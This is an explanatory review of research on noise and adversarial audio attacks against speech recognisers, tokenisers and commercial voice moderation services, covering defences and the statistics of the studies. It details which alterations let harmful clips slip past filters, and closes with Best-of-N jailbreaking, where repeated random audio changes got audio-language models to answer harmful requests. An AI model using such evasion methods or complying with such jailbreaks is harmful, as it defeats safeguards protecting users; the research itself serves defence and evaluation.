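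Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence that the effect of noise isn't proportional to its size. When they increased their optimised noise from half strength to three-quarters, HuBERT's word error rate rose from 59% to 158%. Inside the encoder, the cosine similarity between the clean and altered clips (1 means identical direction) fell from layer to layer, from 0.88 at the first to 0.08 at the last. The study doesn't test whether the gap between random and optimised noise is close to 49 dB, but it reports that the optimised noise did more harm than random noise at 5 dB, which suggests a gap of at least about 10 dB.

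The calculation also holds the total power of the noise fixed. If the limit is instead on the largest change to any one sample, the gap depends on the model. It reaches √d only when every sample has the same influence on the score, and it is smaller when a few samples have most of the influence.

Another assumption is that the noise spreads evenly over all d dimensions. Hiss comes close to this, but the chatter of other people has the same frequencies and rhythm as the target voice, so more of it falls where a speech model is sensitive. Nafez and colleagues added recorded babble at 15 dB to Polish speech. The word error rates of three ordinary recognisers rose from 9.6% to 12.9%, from 8.9% to 15.6% and from 12.2% to 22.6%. These increases of 3 to 10 points are well above the average increase of about one point from hiss at a similar level in the English test, though the languages and most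 of the models differ.

The argument does not cover filtering or speed changes. They are not small by the power measure, and their direction is not random, because what they add to each sample depends on the speech. A randomly chosen speed is one random number, not 80,000 independent ones. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on English speech with hiss at about 15 dB, the open recogniser VibeVoice-ASR had a word error rate of 3.9%. Filtering out some frequencies as well raised it to 20.3%, and changing the speed raised it to 57.5%. The researchers applied these steps as possible defences rather than attacks, and a drastic enough speed change would trouble human listeners too, so the figures don't show that a mild change does this much harm. Even so, testing with hiss alone will underestimate the harm random changes can do.

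Many audio-language models receive speech as tokens from a fixed list, much as language models receive text. A speech tokeniser produces these tokens in two steps. An encoder turns each short stretch of sound into a vector, and quantisation then replaces the vector with the nearest entry in the list. When a vector is close to the border between two entries, a slight change to the sound can produce a different token, just as a small change in spelling can change the tokens for a text. Random noise changed 56% of the tokens from one tokeniser, S3Tokenizer, while optimised noise of the same energy changed 99.9%.

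Changing a speech token usually does less damage than breaking a word, perhaps because neighbouring tokens in the list stand for similar sounds. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to recognise spoken commands from the output of various tokenisers. For most of them, they used the vectors before quantisation. Scores in the table are out of 100.

| Tokeniser | Clean speech | Random noise | Optimised noise |
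|---|---|---|---|
| StableToken | 96.7 | 95.4 | 35.0 |
| XY-Tokenizer | 92.3 | 87.8 | 23.1 |
| MOSS-Audio-Tokenizer | 54.1 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| SNAC | 28.3 | 5.6 | 14.6 |
| DAC | 25.1 | 9.1 | 13.9 |

Random noise lowered StableToken's score by about a point, and its score on the tokens themselves, after quantisation, fell by a similar amount, from 91.0 to 89.5. Unlike the general pattern, random noise hurt SNAC and DAC more than optimised noise did. Both scored poorly even on clean speech, and the optimised noise may have been less effective against them because the researchers had computed it on other encoders.

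### What the attacker knows

The gap between random and optimised noise matters in practice only if an attacker can optimise the noise. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks on speech recognisers by how much of the recording the attacker can use: all of it, only the part already spoken, or none. In the last case, one sound has to work on every clip. Access to the model matters just as much. An attacker who has the model's parameters can use its gradients to optimise the noise. An attacker without them can query the model many times, or work on a similar model and hope that the noise also works on the target.

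These categories overlap, because an attacker could use gradients to compute a sound that works on many clips and then play it through a loudspeaker. Wong and Shen (2025) did the first part in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, computing a short sound that, when placed before a recording, makes the recogniser Whisper stop before it transcribes anything.

| Method | What the attacker needs | A result |
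|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing about the model | Xie and colleagues: hiss at 20 dB left the word error rate within 0.2 points of the original 2% |
| Gradient-based | The model's parameters | Nafez and colleagues: Whisper Medium went from 15.3% to 118.1% on Polish at 27 dB |
| Query-based | Many answers from a model | Nafez and colleagues: adding queries to a gradient attack gave 22.7% on a defended model, against 24.2% for their own gradient attack |
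| Transferred | A similar model's parameters | Zhang and colleagues: seven recognisers not used to compute the noise averaged 41%, against 2.5% on clean speech |
| Reusable | A model's parameters, but not the clip | Wong and Shen: one sound silenced 93–94% of clips on two small Whisper models |
| Over the air | Noise that survives a loudspeaker, a room and a microphone | *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*: listeners heard the noise in most clips designed to survive simulated echo |

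The rows are not a ranking, since the studies used different models, languages and noise levels. Even within one study, more knowledge did not always produce a stronger attack. Xie and colleagues altered three seconds of each recording. Their gradient attack used the complete recording and raised the word error rate to 17.0% at most. Their streaming attack used only the opening of the recording and a language model's prediction of what the speaker would say next, and it raised the rate to 35.6%. An attacker with the complete recording should in principle do at least as well as one who has to predict the rest, so the gradient attack was probably not as strong as it could have been. The streaming attack also benefited from access to the target recogniser, because the researchers had used the recogniser's gradients to train the attack's noise generator.

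Many query-based attacks propose random changes and keep those that increase the error. The result is an optimised perturbation rather than random noise, even though the attack computes no gradient. Nafez and colleagues provide limited evidence on these attacks. For each clip, they took the worse outcome of a gradient attack and a query attack, which hides what the queries contributed. They also ran both attacks against a public model and then transferred the results. An attacker querying a moderation service would learn less from each query if the service returned only "allowed" or "blocked" instead of a score.

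The most disputed point is whether attacks transfer from one model to another, which matters because operators of live filters rarely publish their parameters. Noise that Xie and colleagues computed on one recogniser, Wav2Vec 2.0, raised HuBERT's word error rate from about 2% to as much as 19%. The same noise changed the error rate of a small version of Whisper, which has a different design, by no more than 1.5 percentage points. Wong and Shen's sound did not transfer even between two sizes of Whisper, silencing about 95% of clips on the larger one and none on the smaller.

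Zhang and colleagues had more success because they computed their noise on several different encoders at once. They found that much of its effect came from a single direction to which all the encoders were sensitive. The full attack gave HuBERT a word error rate of 192%, compared with 155% for this direction alone and 26% for the noise with this direction removed. Their headline average of 61% over nine recognisers is inflated because it includes two systems whose encoders they used to compute the noise. The other seven ranged from 20% to 64%. Random noise slightly louder than the attack left the same seven at under 4% on average.

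Transfer is easiest when the target was built from a public model. Many organisations download an open recogniser and fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on their own recordings. Nafez and colleagues did this with four open models in Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They then computed noise on the public originals, without querying the fine-tuned versions, and this noise raised the average word error rate of the fine-tuned versions from 16.4% to 92.6%. Keeping the fine-tuned parameters secret therefore gave little protection. Roblox also used open encoders to help train its voice classifiers, but these output labels rather than transcripts, and the experiment didn't measure how such noise would affect a classifier.

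A reusable sound saves an attacker from working on each clip separately. Xie and colleagues' version raised the average word error rate to 13.8% when there was no delay between the clean opening and the noise, which is well short of silencing the recogniser. Wong and Shen's sound is more worrying for a filter that relies on transcripts, because it can leave the transcript empty, with nothing to flag. An operator could check for clips that have an audible voice but produced no text. Wong and Shen found that removing high frequencies weakened the sound, while telephone-style compression did not. They tested only two of the smallest Whisper models and ran most experiments once.

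Over-the-air attacks have the least recent evidence behind them. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (2018) played altered clips aloud, recorded them and counted a success only if the recogniser transcribed the attacker's chosen phrase perfectly. Someone trying to get past a filter has an easier goal, since any harmless transcript will do. But the loudspeaker, room and microphone all alter the optimised noise, and HuBERT's results with the time-shifted noise suggest that small misalignments can remove most of its effect. Noise that tolerates such changes tends to be more audible. Xie and colleagues leave over-the-air tests of their attack to future work. Random noise doesn't depend on alignment, so a fan next to a player's microphone has about the same effect as the same hiss added in software.

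### Training models to withstand altered sound

The obvious defence is to remove the noise before the model receives the audio, and this works well for hiss. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, a denoising program cut VibeVoice-ASR's word error rate from 3.9% to 1.7% on speech with hiss, and from 104% to 43% on speech with their optimised noise. A rate of 43% is still far too high for a usable transcript. The best cleaning method, AudioPure, lowered the rate with optimised noise to 22%, but it more than doubled the error rate on speech with ordinary hiss.

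Nafez and colleagues changed the model instead. The standard method, adversarial fine-tuning, repeatedly computes noise that damages the current model's transcriptions and trains the model to transcribe the noisy clips correctly. Their method, TransferBreaker, concentrates on the noise an outsider is most likely to have. On average, half of its noisy training clips carry noise computed on the public model alone, and the rest carry noise computed jointly on the public model and the new model being trained. The training also rewards the new model for keeping its internal vectors for a noisy clip close to the public model's vectors for the clean one. The table gives word error rates as percentages.

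| Training | Clean speech | Noise from the public model | Noise from an attacker who knows the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 16.4 | 92.6 | not reported |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 20.3 | 42.8 | 45.0 |
| TransferBreaker | 18.9 | 27.8 | 43.1 |

The first two columns average over four models and three languages, and the last over three models and two languages. An attacker who knows the defence can train a copy of the defended model on other recordings and compute the noise on the copy. Against this attack, TransferBreaker's advantage over the standard method shrinks from 15 points to 2. Against noise computed directly on the defended model, the two methods perform about equally, with word error rates between 54% and 62%. TransferBreaker is therefore a strong defence against an attacker who uses only the public model, but only a modest one against better-prepared attackers.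 It also lowers accuracy on clean speech by 2.5 points. One training pass through 30 hours of Polish on one graphics card took 5.2 hours with TransferBreaker and 25 minutes with ordinary fine-tuning.

Nafez and colleagues also tested changes that were not optimised to cause errors. Background babble raised the error rates of the three TransferBreaker models by 1.2 to 3.9 points, compared with 3.3 to 10.4 for the ordinary models. A low-bitrate phone codec raised them by 3.6 to 8.3 points, compared with 8.2 to 16.9. Training against optimised noise thus also gave some protection against everyday distortion. With babble, however, one TransferBreaker model still made slightly more errors than its ordinary counterpart, because its error rate on clean speech was already higher.

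Zhang and colleagues built their defence, ROSETok, into the speech tokeniser, so that any model that uses it might benefit. They added random noise to the training speech and taught the tokeniser to reconstruct the clean recording, while keeping its internal vectors close to those of Whisper's encoder. In a smaller experiment, leaving the noise out of training lowered the score for recognising commands in noisy speech from 60.0 to 11.4, but raised the score on clean speech from 61.1 to 69.3. Training with noise therefore greatly improved recognition of noisy speech, with some loss of accuracy on clean recordings.

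On the same command test as the other tokenisers, ROSETok scored 93.0 on clean speech, 92.9 with random noise and 62.4 with optimised noise. Training with only random noise removed almost all of the effect of random noise and left ROSETok well ahead of StableToken's 35.0 on optimised noise. The researchers then continued the training with 2,000 clips altered by their own attack. The score on optimised noise rose to 77.9, but the score on random noise fell to 89.3. This second version was tested against the same kind of attack used in its training, so 77.9 is probably too optimistic for other attacks. For an operator concerned mainly with microphone hiss, the first version is the better choice.

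## Tests of moderation services with altered clips

In *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) directly measured how often moderation systems miss harmful clips that have been altered. They used their testing framework, MTAM, on five commercial moderation services and the first version of Roblox's open voice classifier. An operator can't work out from word error rates how many insults a filter will miss, because a recogniser can get several words wrong and still write the offensive one.

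Metamorphic testing is a way to find faults in software when nobody can state the exact correct output. The tester changes the input in a way that should leave the output the same, then checks whether the output changes. For example, if a moderation service flags a clip containing an insult, it should still flag the clip after the tester adds an echo.

### Fourteen families of alteration

To find out how people alter clips in practice, the researchers collected 2,000 clips from YouTube, TikTok, the Chinese messaging app WeChat and the Chinese video site Bilibili. Twenty annotators judged whether each clip was toxic, whether someone had altered it on purpose to get past moderation, and how. They verified 1,603 of the clips, slightly more than half in English and the rest in Chinese. The researchers used the toxic ones to define 14 families of alteration.

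The pilot study is good evidence that clips like these circulate, but weaker evidence of why. The annotators had to judge intent by ear, and the collection included pranks and gaming videos, in which people often distort their voices as a joke. Some of the clips were synthetic speech that the researchers had made from everyday text messages. The study also doesn't report how common each alteration was.

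Five of the families change one basic property of the sound: its speed, pitch, volume, position between the left and right speakers (panning), or mix with other sounds, such as added noise. Seven more combine these basic changes. Dynamic compression, which is unrelated to file compression, narrows the gap between loud and quiet passages. Bass boost makes the low frequencies louder, tremolo makes the voice waver, and distortion cuts off the peaks of the wave and adds overtones. Echo and reverb imitate reflections from walls. Ring modulation multiplies the speech by a steady tone, which gives the voice a metallic, robotic sound.

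The remaining two families change the speech itself, by replacing a word with one that sounds similar or breaking up a phrase with pauses and repetitions. The researchers picked influential words for these changes, so the changes are closer to the deliberate respellings in text studies than to random changes in sound.

Some of the other 12 alterations aren't strictly random either. The researchers tuned the settings with a grid search, trying many combinations and keeping the best. They required the altered clips to be realistic and keep their meaning, but it isn't clear whether they also favoured settings that made a service miss harmful clips. If they did, the alterations are partly optimised, and random settings would cause fewer misses. Added noise is the closest to a random change, because software generates new random noise for each clip.

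### The services and the clips

AssemblyAI and Gladia, two speech-software companies, screened the English clips, and Baidu, Tencent and NextData screened the Chinese ones. None of the five has published how its system works, but Wang and colleagues infer from their responses that most transcribe the sound and then moderate the text. Roblox's classifier, by contrast, works on the sound alone.

The researchers made the test clips by having text-to-speech software read harmful text from existing collections of tweets, chat messages, web novels and spam. They made 100 clips for each category: abuse and sexual content in English, and insults, sexual content and spam in Chinese. Tencent didn't offer moderation of spoken insults, so they tested it only on the other two Chinese categories.

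Each service then screened the unaltered clips. Gladia flagged 79 of the 100 abusive clips and 60 of the sexual ones, while AssemblyAI flagged 88 abusive clips and 99 sexual ones. Baidu flagged 86 insults and 97 sexual clips but only 50 spam messages. The researchers altered only the clips that a service had flagged, so the "error finding rate" they report is a miss rate.

Synthetic speech makes the test easy to control but less realistic. The voice probably has little anger, and the clip has no microphone hiss or cross-talk, so any added noise is the only noise in it. In a real voice chat, the same noise would add to any noise already there.

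It may also put the open classifier at a disadvantage. Roblox trained this version on voice chat, so a synthetic voice reading a tweet was probably unlike most of its training data. The classifier's closest label to pornography is "dating and sexting". Before alteration, it flagged 94 of the abusive clips but only 71 of the sexual ones.

### What listeners heard

A filter should not be faulted for missing speech that an alteration has made unintelligible. Three annotators therefore rated 2,000 randomly chosen pairs of an altered clip and its original, hearing one clip at a time in shuffled order. On a scale from 1 to 5, the altered clips averaged 4.91 for toxicity, 4.29 for recognisability and 4.07 for resemblance to what real users do. The annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.83 on a measure where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

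The toxicity rating is strong evidence that the alterations didn't change the moderation label. The evidence that the words remained intelligible is weaker, because the annotators didn't write down what they heard and the study doesn't report the question used for the recognisability score. The annotators had also received content warnings, and people who expect abuse may hear it more easily in a garbled clip.

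The bigger problem is that the researchers report only one average for all the alterations. If listeners could barely follow one of the 13 alterations and gave it a 2, the overall score would still be 4.29 if the other 12 averaged 4.48. The metallic, distorted or heavily echoing clips are the most likely to be hard to follow, and some of these produced the highest miss rates.

### Noise and ring modulation

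The table gives the miss rates for insults, as percentages. The researchers did not test pauses and repetitions in English.

| Alteration | Gladia | AssemblyAI | Baidu | NextData | Roblox's open classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 7.6 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 5.2 | 18.1 |
| Dynamic compression | 1.3 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Panning | 0.0 | 0.0 | 50.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Pitch shift | 4.4 | 1.1 | 26.7 | 3.1 | 40.4 |
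| Speed change | 3.8 | 1.1 | 36.0 | 24.6 | 54.3 |
| Echo | 21.5 | 3.4 | 24.4 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Distortion | 21.5 | 6.8 | 100.0 | 3.3 | 26.6 |
| Reverb | 73.4 | 21.6 | 34.9 | 21.9 | 12.8 |
| Tremolo | 70.9 | 8.0 | 20.9 | 33.3 | 29.8 |
| Bass boost | 79.7 | 38.6 | 43.0 | 26.0 | 96.8 |
| Ring modulation | 84.8 | 75.0 | 44.2 | 96.9 | 58.5 |
| Similar-sounding words | 46.2 | 40.4 | 39.5 | 16.7 | 28.7 |
| Pauses and repetitions | – | – | 31.4 | 0.0 | – |

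Noise had little effect on the four commercial services. The percentages correspond to a combined 12 misses out of 349 noisy insults. The open classifier missed 17 of 94. The study gives no signal-to-noise ratio, so these rates can't be compared with the word error rates that other researchers measured at 15 or 20 dB.

The result for insults doesn't extend to sexual content and spam. Baidu missed 1.2% of the noisy insults, but 26.8% of the noisy sexual clips and 38% of the noisy spam. Tencent missed 21.2% of the sexual clips and 23.1% of the spam. One explanation is that many insults contain a swear word that is enough to identify them even if the recogniser gets the rest wrong, whereas identifying spam depends on the meaning of the whole message. Another is that Baidu caught only half of the spam before noise was added, so many of the messages it flagged may have been close to the threshold.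 That can't explain the sexual clips, since Baidu had flagged 97 out of 100 of them without noise.

*The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) provides some independent evidence that transcription withstands noise well. It compares models that take in sound directly with systems that transcribe speech with Whisper and pass the text to a language model. When background chatter was as loud as the speaker, one Whisper-based system lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy on tasks that depend only on the words, while the direct models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of those tasks. The paper attributes Whisper's robustness to the 680,000 hours of varied audio in its training. The tasks were not moderation, but the pattern is the same as in MTAM, where Roblox's classifier, which uses no transcript, missed noisy insults most often. But that classifier was also trained on far less audio than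 Whisper, so its design may not be the cause.

Ring modulation did much more damage than noise to every system in the table. The reason lies in what multiplication does to a frequency. A vowel is a sum of many pure tones. If one of them has frequency f, and the steady tone has frequency c, their product is

sin(2πft) × sin(2πct) = ½ cos(2π(f − c)t) − ½ cos(2π(f + c)t)

Ring modulation replaces every tone in the voice with two weaker ones, one above and one below the original frequency. Speech recognition depends heavily on where the strong frequencies are, because their positions distinguish one vowel from another. On a spectrogram, added noise makes the background greyer but leaves the stripes of speech in the right places, while ring modulation doubles the number of stripes and puts nearly all of them in the wrong place.

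Ring modulation is also a very large change by the standard formula. The multiplied speech has half the power of the original and is almost unrelated to it sample by sample, so the difference between the two has about 1.5 times the power of the original. That is a signal-to-noise ratio of −1.8 dB, equivalent to noise louder than the voice. The argument about random directions doesn't apply here, because the change depends on the speech. The results therefore don't show that ring modulation does more damage than noise of equal power.

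Comparing tremolo with ring modulation gives a rough idea of how much the shifted frequencies matter. Tremolo also multiplies the speech by a tone, but the tone is so slow that the new frequencies are very close to the old ones, and the effect then adds the original speech back in. All five systems had a lower miss rate with tremolo than with ring modulation. AssemblyAI's fell from 75.0% to 8.0% and NextData's from 96.9% to 33.3%, though Gladia's fell only to 70.9%. Part of the difference may come from adding back the original speech.

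Bass boost fits this explanation less well. It doesn't shift any frequencies, and a headset or music app might do something similar, yet the open classifier missed 96.8% of the boosted insults and all of the boosted sexual clips. The researchers didn't investigate the cause, but the extra bass may have pushed the loudest samples past the maximum a file can hold, or made the rest of the voice faint by comparison.

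Unfamiliarity probably matters too, since training recordings often contain noise but rarely ring-modulated speech. Hiss was also among the weaker alterations in work on a different task, detecting synthetic voices. *Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a system that learns which alterations to concentrate on when testing a detector. It gave high weights to pitch shifts, speed changes and two kinds of audio compression, and much lower weights to hiss and inserted silence.

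### Failures peculiar to one service

Baidu missed 50.6% of the insults after panning, while Gladia, AssemblyAI, NextData and the open classifier missed none. Panning only makes the voice louder on one side, so it should hardly affect intelligibility.

The miss rate for insults equals 87 out of 172. Since 172 is twice Baidu's 86 insult clips, the researchers probably tested each clip once with the voice on the left and once on the right. The service would miss about half of these if it used only one channel. However, the same fault should have affected half of the sexual clips and spam too, and Baidu missed only 19.1% and 31.0% of those. The handling of stereo is still a more likely cause than the speech model. Using only one channel would not be unusual. The third version of Roblox's open classifier, for example, takes only the first channel of a stereo file.

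Baidu's results for distortion are even stranger. It missed 100% of the insults, 97.9% of the sexual clips and 100% of the spam, whereas NextData missed at most 3.3% in any category. If the distorted Chinese speech had been unintelligible, NextData would have missed many clips too. Baidu's service may have failed to process these files and returned no violation by default, but the researchers don't report checking this.

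An alteration that is harmless to one service can be disastrous for another, even when both probably transcribe the speech. An operator therefore can't rely on a competitor's test results, and a single miss rate can't describe audio moderation as a whole.

### How reliable the figures are

The study's published average miss rates are higher than the averages of its own detailed results: 38.6% versus 34.8% for Gladia, 18.3% versus 16.0% for AssemblyAI, 35.1% versus 34.9% for Baidu, 16.7% versus 15.4% for NextData and 51.1% versus 46.1% for Tencent. Leaving out panning gives exactly the published averages for Baidu and NextData, but only narrows the gap for the other three.

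Wang and colleagues report three different averages for the open classifier: 45.7% in the abstract, 49.3% in the discussion of the results and 57.2% in the comparison with optimised attacks. The detailed results average 41.7%, or 45.5% without panning. The 57.2% figure is close to the 56.9% average for sexual content alone without panning, so Wang and colleagues may have compared the optimised attacks with only the category in which the classifier did worst.

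The averages would be of limited use even if they all agreed. They give ring modulation the same weight as added noise, although a moderator is much more likely to encounter noise. Adding three mild alterations to the list would lower every average without improving any service.

Some of the individual rates also seem to rest on fewer clips than the study reports. Tencent reportedly flagged 53 sexual clips before alteration, but nearly all its miss rates for that category are multiples of 1/33. It reportedly flagged 33 spam clips, but its miss rates for spam are multiples of 1/13. NextData's rates for sexual content and spam fit 30 clips each, not the reported 97 and 48. Perhaps the researchers tested only some of the flagged clips, or the counts come from a different round of testing.

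This greatly affects what the rates can show. Tencent's 23.1% for noisy spam would be three misses out of 13, which is compatible with a true rate from under 10% to about 50%. The insult results are more reliable, since most of them fit the stated counts. Gladia's 7.6% is six misses out of 79, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.5% to 16%. The gap between noise and ring modulation is far too large to be due to chance.

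AssemblyAI missed none of its 88 noisy insults, but its true miss rate could still be above zero. If that rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent clips is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who read reports of operations with no complications. For 88 clips it gives 3.4%, and a service with that miss rate would still miss none of them about one time in 20.

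### The comparison with optimised attacks

Wang and colleagues also ran four optimised attacks on the open English classifier and on a Chinese one. Two use the model's gradients. The fast gradient sign method changes every sample by the same amount, in whichever direction lowers the score. Projected gradient descent does this repeatedly in smaller steps.

The other two attacks use only the model's outputs. Boundary Attack starts with a clip that the model passes and moves it step by step towards the harmful original, keeping each step only if the model still passes the result. Zeroth-order optimisation makes small trial edits to the clip and estimates the gradient from how the score changes.

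| Method | Needs the model's gradients | Miss rate, English | Miss rate, Chinese | Queries per clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | Yes | 79.1% | 85.6% | 4.0 |
| Projected gradient descent | Yes | 90.5% | 88.5% | 10.0 |
| Boundary Attack | No | 35.0% | 29.9% | 10.0 |
| Zeroth-order optimisation | No | 10.5% | 25.3% | 24.8 |
| MTAM, average | No | 57.2% | 41.4% | 1.0 |

The gradient attacks did best, as expected. The researchers emphasise that MTAM, using a single query per clip, beat both query-based attacks, but they limited those attacks to only about 10 iterations. In a five-second clip, 25 queries can explore at most 25 of 80,000 directions, and by the square-root rule for linear classifiers such an attack would need about 57 times the amplitude of the best-aimed noise. Boundary Attack even raised the model's confidence on some clips, by up to 40.9%. The comparison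 is fair for an attacker who can send only a few queries, but it greatly underestimates one who can send thousands.

MTAM's average also doesn't represent random perturbations well, since much of it comes from ring modulation, bass boost and other effects. With added noise alone, the open classifier missed 18.1% of insults and 26.8% of sexual content, well below the 90.5% it missed under projected gradient descent. This agrees with the theory that random noise is weak, but it doesn't show how much weaker it is than optimised noise, because the researchers didn't match the loudness of the two. Their limit for the gradient attacks was loose enough to allow noise about as loud as ordinary speech, and they report no listener ratings for the optimised clips.

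### Retraining on the altered clips

The researchers then tried to fix Roblox's open classifier by continuing its training on altered clips. For each alteration, they made 100 clips of insults, 100 of sexual content and 100 of harmless speech. They made extra versions for pitch and for similar-sounding words, a category that in this experiment included Indian and Singaporean accents. They used 20% of the clips for training and another 20% for testing. According to the abstract, the miss rate after this training was "nearly 0%".

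The detailed results are good but don't support that claim. Averaged over the 12 alterations, the miss rate fell from 50.4% to 6.6% for insults and from 62.9% to 7.0% for sexual content. It reached zero in only six of the 24 combinations of alteration and category. The classifier still missed 40% of the insults with boosted bass, down from 100%.

| Alteration | Insults, before | Insults, after | Sexual content, before | Sexual content, after |
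|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 35.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Panning | 20.0% | 0.0% | 35.0% | 10.0% |
| Speed change | 25.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 5.0% |
| Ring modulation | 95.0% | 5.0% | 100.0% | 15.0% |
| Bass boost | 100.0% | 40.0% | 100.0% | 5.0% |

Most of these percentages come from only 20 test clips, so a single clip changes the rate by 5 points, and the 40% is eight clips. The retrained model caught all but one of the boosted sexual clips, so it is hard to explain why bass boost remained so effective for insults, though chance may be part of the reason.

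The miss rates before retraining also differ from those in the main test. Panning caused no misses there, but here the classifier missed 20% of the panned insults and 35% of the panned sexual clips. It missed the same shares of the dynamically compressed clips. The rates probably differ because the retraining test included clips the classifier had never flagged, even unaltered. If so, part of the improvement came from better recognition of synthetic abuse in general and would have appeared even if the training clips had not been altered. Retraining a second copy of the classifier on unaltered versions of the same clips would have shown how large that part was.

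After retraining, the classifier wrongly flagged 12 of the 300 harmless test clips, up from four. The researchers call this a slight and acceptable loss. The counts are too small to estimate the rate precisely, but at Roblox's peak traffic, an increase from 1.3% to 4% would mean up to about 270 more wrong flags per second.

### Protection against new alterations

The researchers retrained and tested the classifier on the same 12 alterations, so the experiment can't show how it would handle a new one. Operators need to know this because people who want to get past a filter will try something else once an old trick stops working. The researchers acknowledge that their list could become outdated, and they propose repeating the process of collecting new clips, identifying the alterations, and retraining.

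The study of synthetic-voice detectors comes closer to a test because its researchers left one alteration out of training at a time and measured average accuracy on altered audio. Accuracy was 0.74 when training included every alteration. It fell to 0.68 without EnCodec, a neural network that compresses sound, and to 0.70 without pitch shifts. Leaving out changes of speed lowered it by only 0.01, and leaving out quantisation, which rounds the samples to fewer possible values, did not lower it. Training on the other alterations therefore seems to have made up for some of the missing ones, but not all. Because the score is an average, the loss of 0.06 without EnCodec could be a small decline across all alterations or a large one on EnCodec alone.

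Results for text classifiers are less encouraging, since learning one kind of misspelling gave BERT little protection against the others. Kang and colleagues also tried existing methods for teaching a model new changes without erasing the old ones, but these did worse than simply continuing the training on each new kind as it appeared. Training may carry over better between alterations to sound, because many of them overlap physically, unlike text changes such as swapping in a Cyrillic letter and dropping a vowel. For example, echo and reverb both add delayed copies of the voice, so learning to handle one probably helps with the other.

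Nobody appears to have published a repeat of MTAM's test on the same services. The original results probably date from around the start of 2025, and any of the five companies may have changed its system since. In the most similar later test, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *Synthetic Voices, Real Threats* that Whisper followed by OpenAI's text moderation flagged at least 66% of harmful synthetic clips, but substantially fewer after optimised changes.

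Roblox has replaced the classifier that MTAM tested. It trained the 2026 version on 250,000 hours of machine-labelled speech and 29,000 hours labelled by people, over 100 times as much as the first version. The larger training set must include many more recordings with bad microphones, noisy rooms and voice effects, so the new model should miss fewer altered clips. Roblox has published the new model's recall only for ordinary recordings, but the model is free to download, so anyone with MTAM's clips could compare the two versions.

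## What happens when random changes are tried many times

Wang and colleagues sent each altered clip to a service once. But if the service blocks a clip, the sender can alter the original in a different way and try again, so a change that rarely works may still succeed eventually.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose that a random alteration gets a certain clip past a filter with probability p. It fails with probability 1 − p, so N independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The probability that at least one succeeds is

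1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If p is 3%, the chance of at least one success is 26% after ten attempts, passes one half at the 23rd, and reaches 95% after a hundred.

The formula holds for a single clip. Studies usually report an average p over many clips, and putting that average into the formula gives the wrong answer if p differs between clips. If half of them have p = 6% and half have p = 0, the average is still 3%, but the success rate can't exceed 50% however many attempts are made, because the clips with p = 0 never pass. The table compares three sets of clips with the same average.

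| Clips | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All have p = 3% | 3% | 26% | 95% | 100% |
| p spread evenly from 0 to 6% | 3% | 25% | 84% | 98% |
| Half have p = 6%, half have p = 0 | 3% | 23% | 50% | 50% |

The three sets have similar success rates after ten attempts but very different ones after a hundred. For a given average, success grows fastest when all clips have the same chance p of passing, and it doesn't grow at all when some clips always pass and the others never do. Gladia missed 7.6% of noisy insults, so over ten attempts with fresh noise it could miss anywhere from 7.6% to 55% of them at least once. To narrow that range, a tester would have to send each clip many times.

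### Up to 7,200 attempts per request

The best-known experiment of this kind, *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024), tested refusals rather than a filter. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to comply with a request its developers trained it to refuse. People read aloud 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test collection. For each attempt, software applied a new random combination of changes to speed, pitch and volume and added background noise, music and speech. It stopped when the model gave a harmful answer or after 7,200 attempts.

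GPT-4o graded the answers, and the researchers checked by hand every answer it flagged as harmful. This check is essential because a grader that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000 would almost certainly produce at least one false success in 7,200 attempts.

The researchers also ran the experiment on written requests, with scrambled letters, random capitals and altered characters. The table shows the share of requests that got a harmful answer within 7,200 attempts.

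| Model | Spoken requests | Written requests |
|---|---|---|
| DiVA, an open audio-language model | 87% | – |
| GPT-4o | 71% | 87.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 71% | 61.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 59% | 47.7% |

These rates are high for alterations that do little on their own. In a separate test with synthetic voices, changing one property of the sound raised the success rate by at most about 5 percentage points. Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with none of the 159 requests when the researchers sent each one once as unaltered text. All the models date from 2024, so the rates are not estimates for current products.

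The two Gemini models complied more often with altered speech than with altered spelling, while GPT-4o did the opposite, so neither medium was consistently safer. The comparison is rough, because there is no way to say how much added noise equals one scrambled word, and the spoken version of GPT-4o was a separate service, the Realtime API. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the gap between speech and text is about 18 requests out of 159. For GPT-4o, according to a footnote to the single-change test, rate limits allowed audio results for only 74 requests, and it is unclear whether the 71% is also based on those 74. If it is, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way, which is still smaller than the gap.

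### Why success keeps rising slowly

Hughes and colleagues found that the results for most models fit a simple law:

−log(success) = aN^(−b)

Here, success is the share of requests that the model answers harmfully within N attempts, and a and b are constants fitted to each model. When success is close to 100%, the left side nearly equals the share of requests that the model has not yet answered harmfully. Each tenfold increase in attempts divides the left side by 10ᵇ.

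GPT-4o's results on text prompts illustrate this. The success rate was 49.4% at 100 attempts and 74.4% at 1,000, so −log(success rate) fell from 0.71 to 0.30, a factor of about 2.4. Dividing by the same factor again predicts a success rate of 88.3% at 10,000 attempts, and the measured rate was 88.7%. For the audio models, fitting the law to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 7,200 with an average error of 2.5 percentage points.

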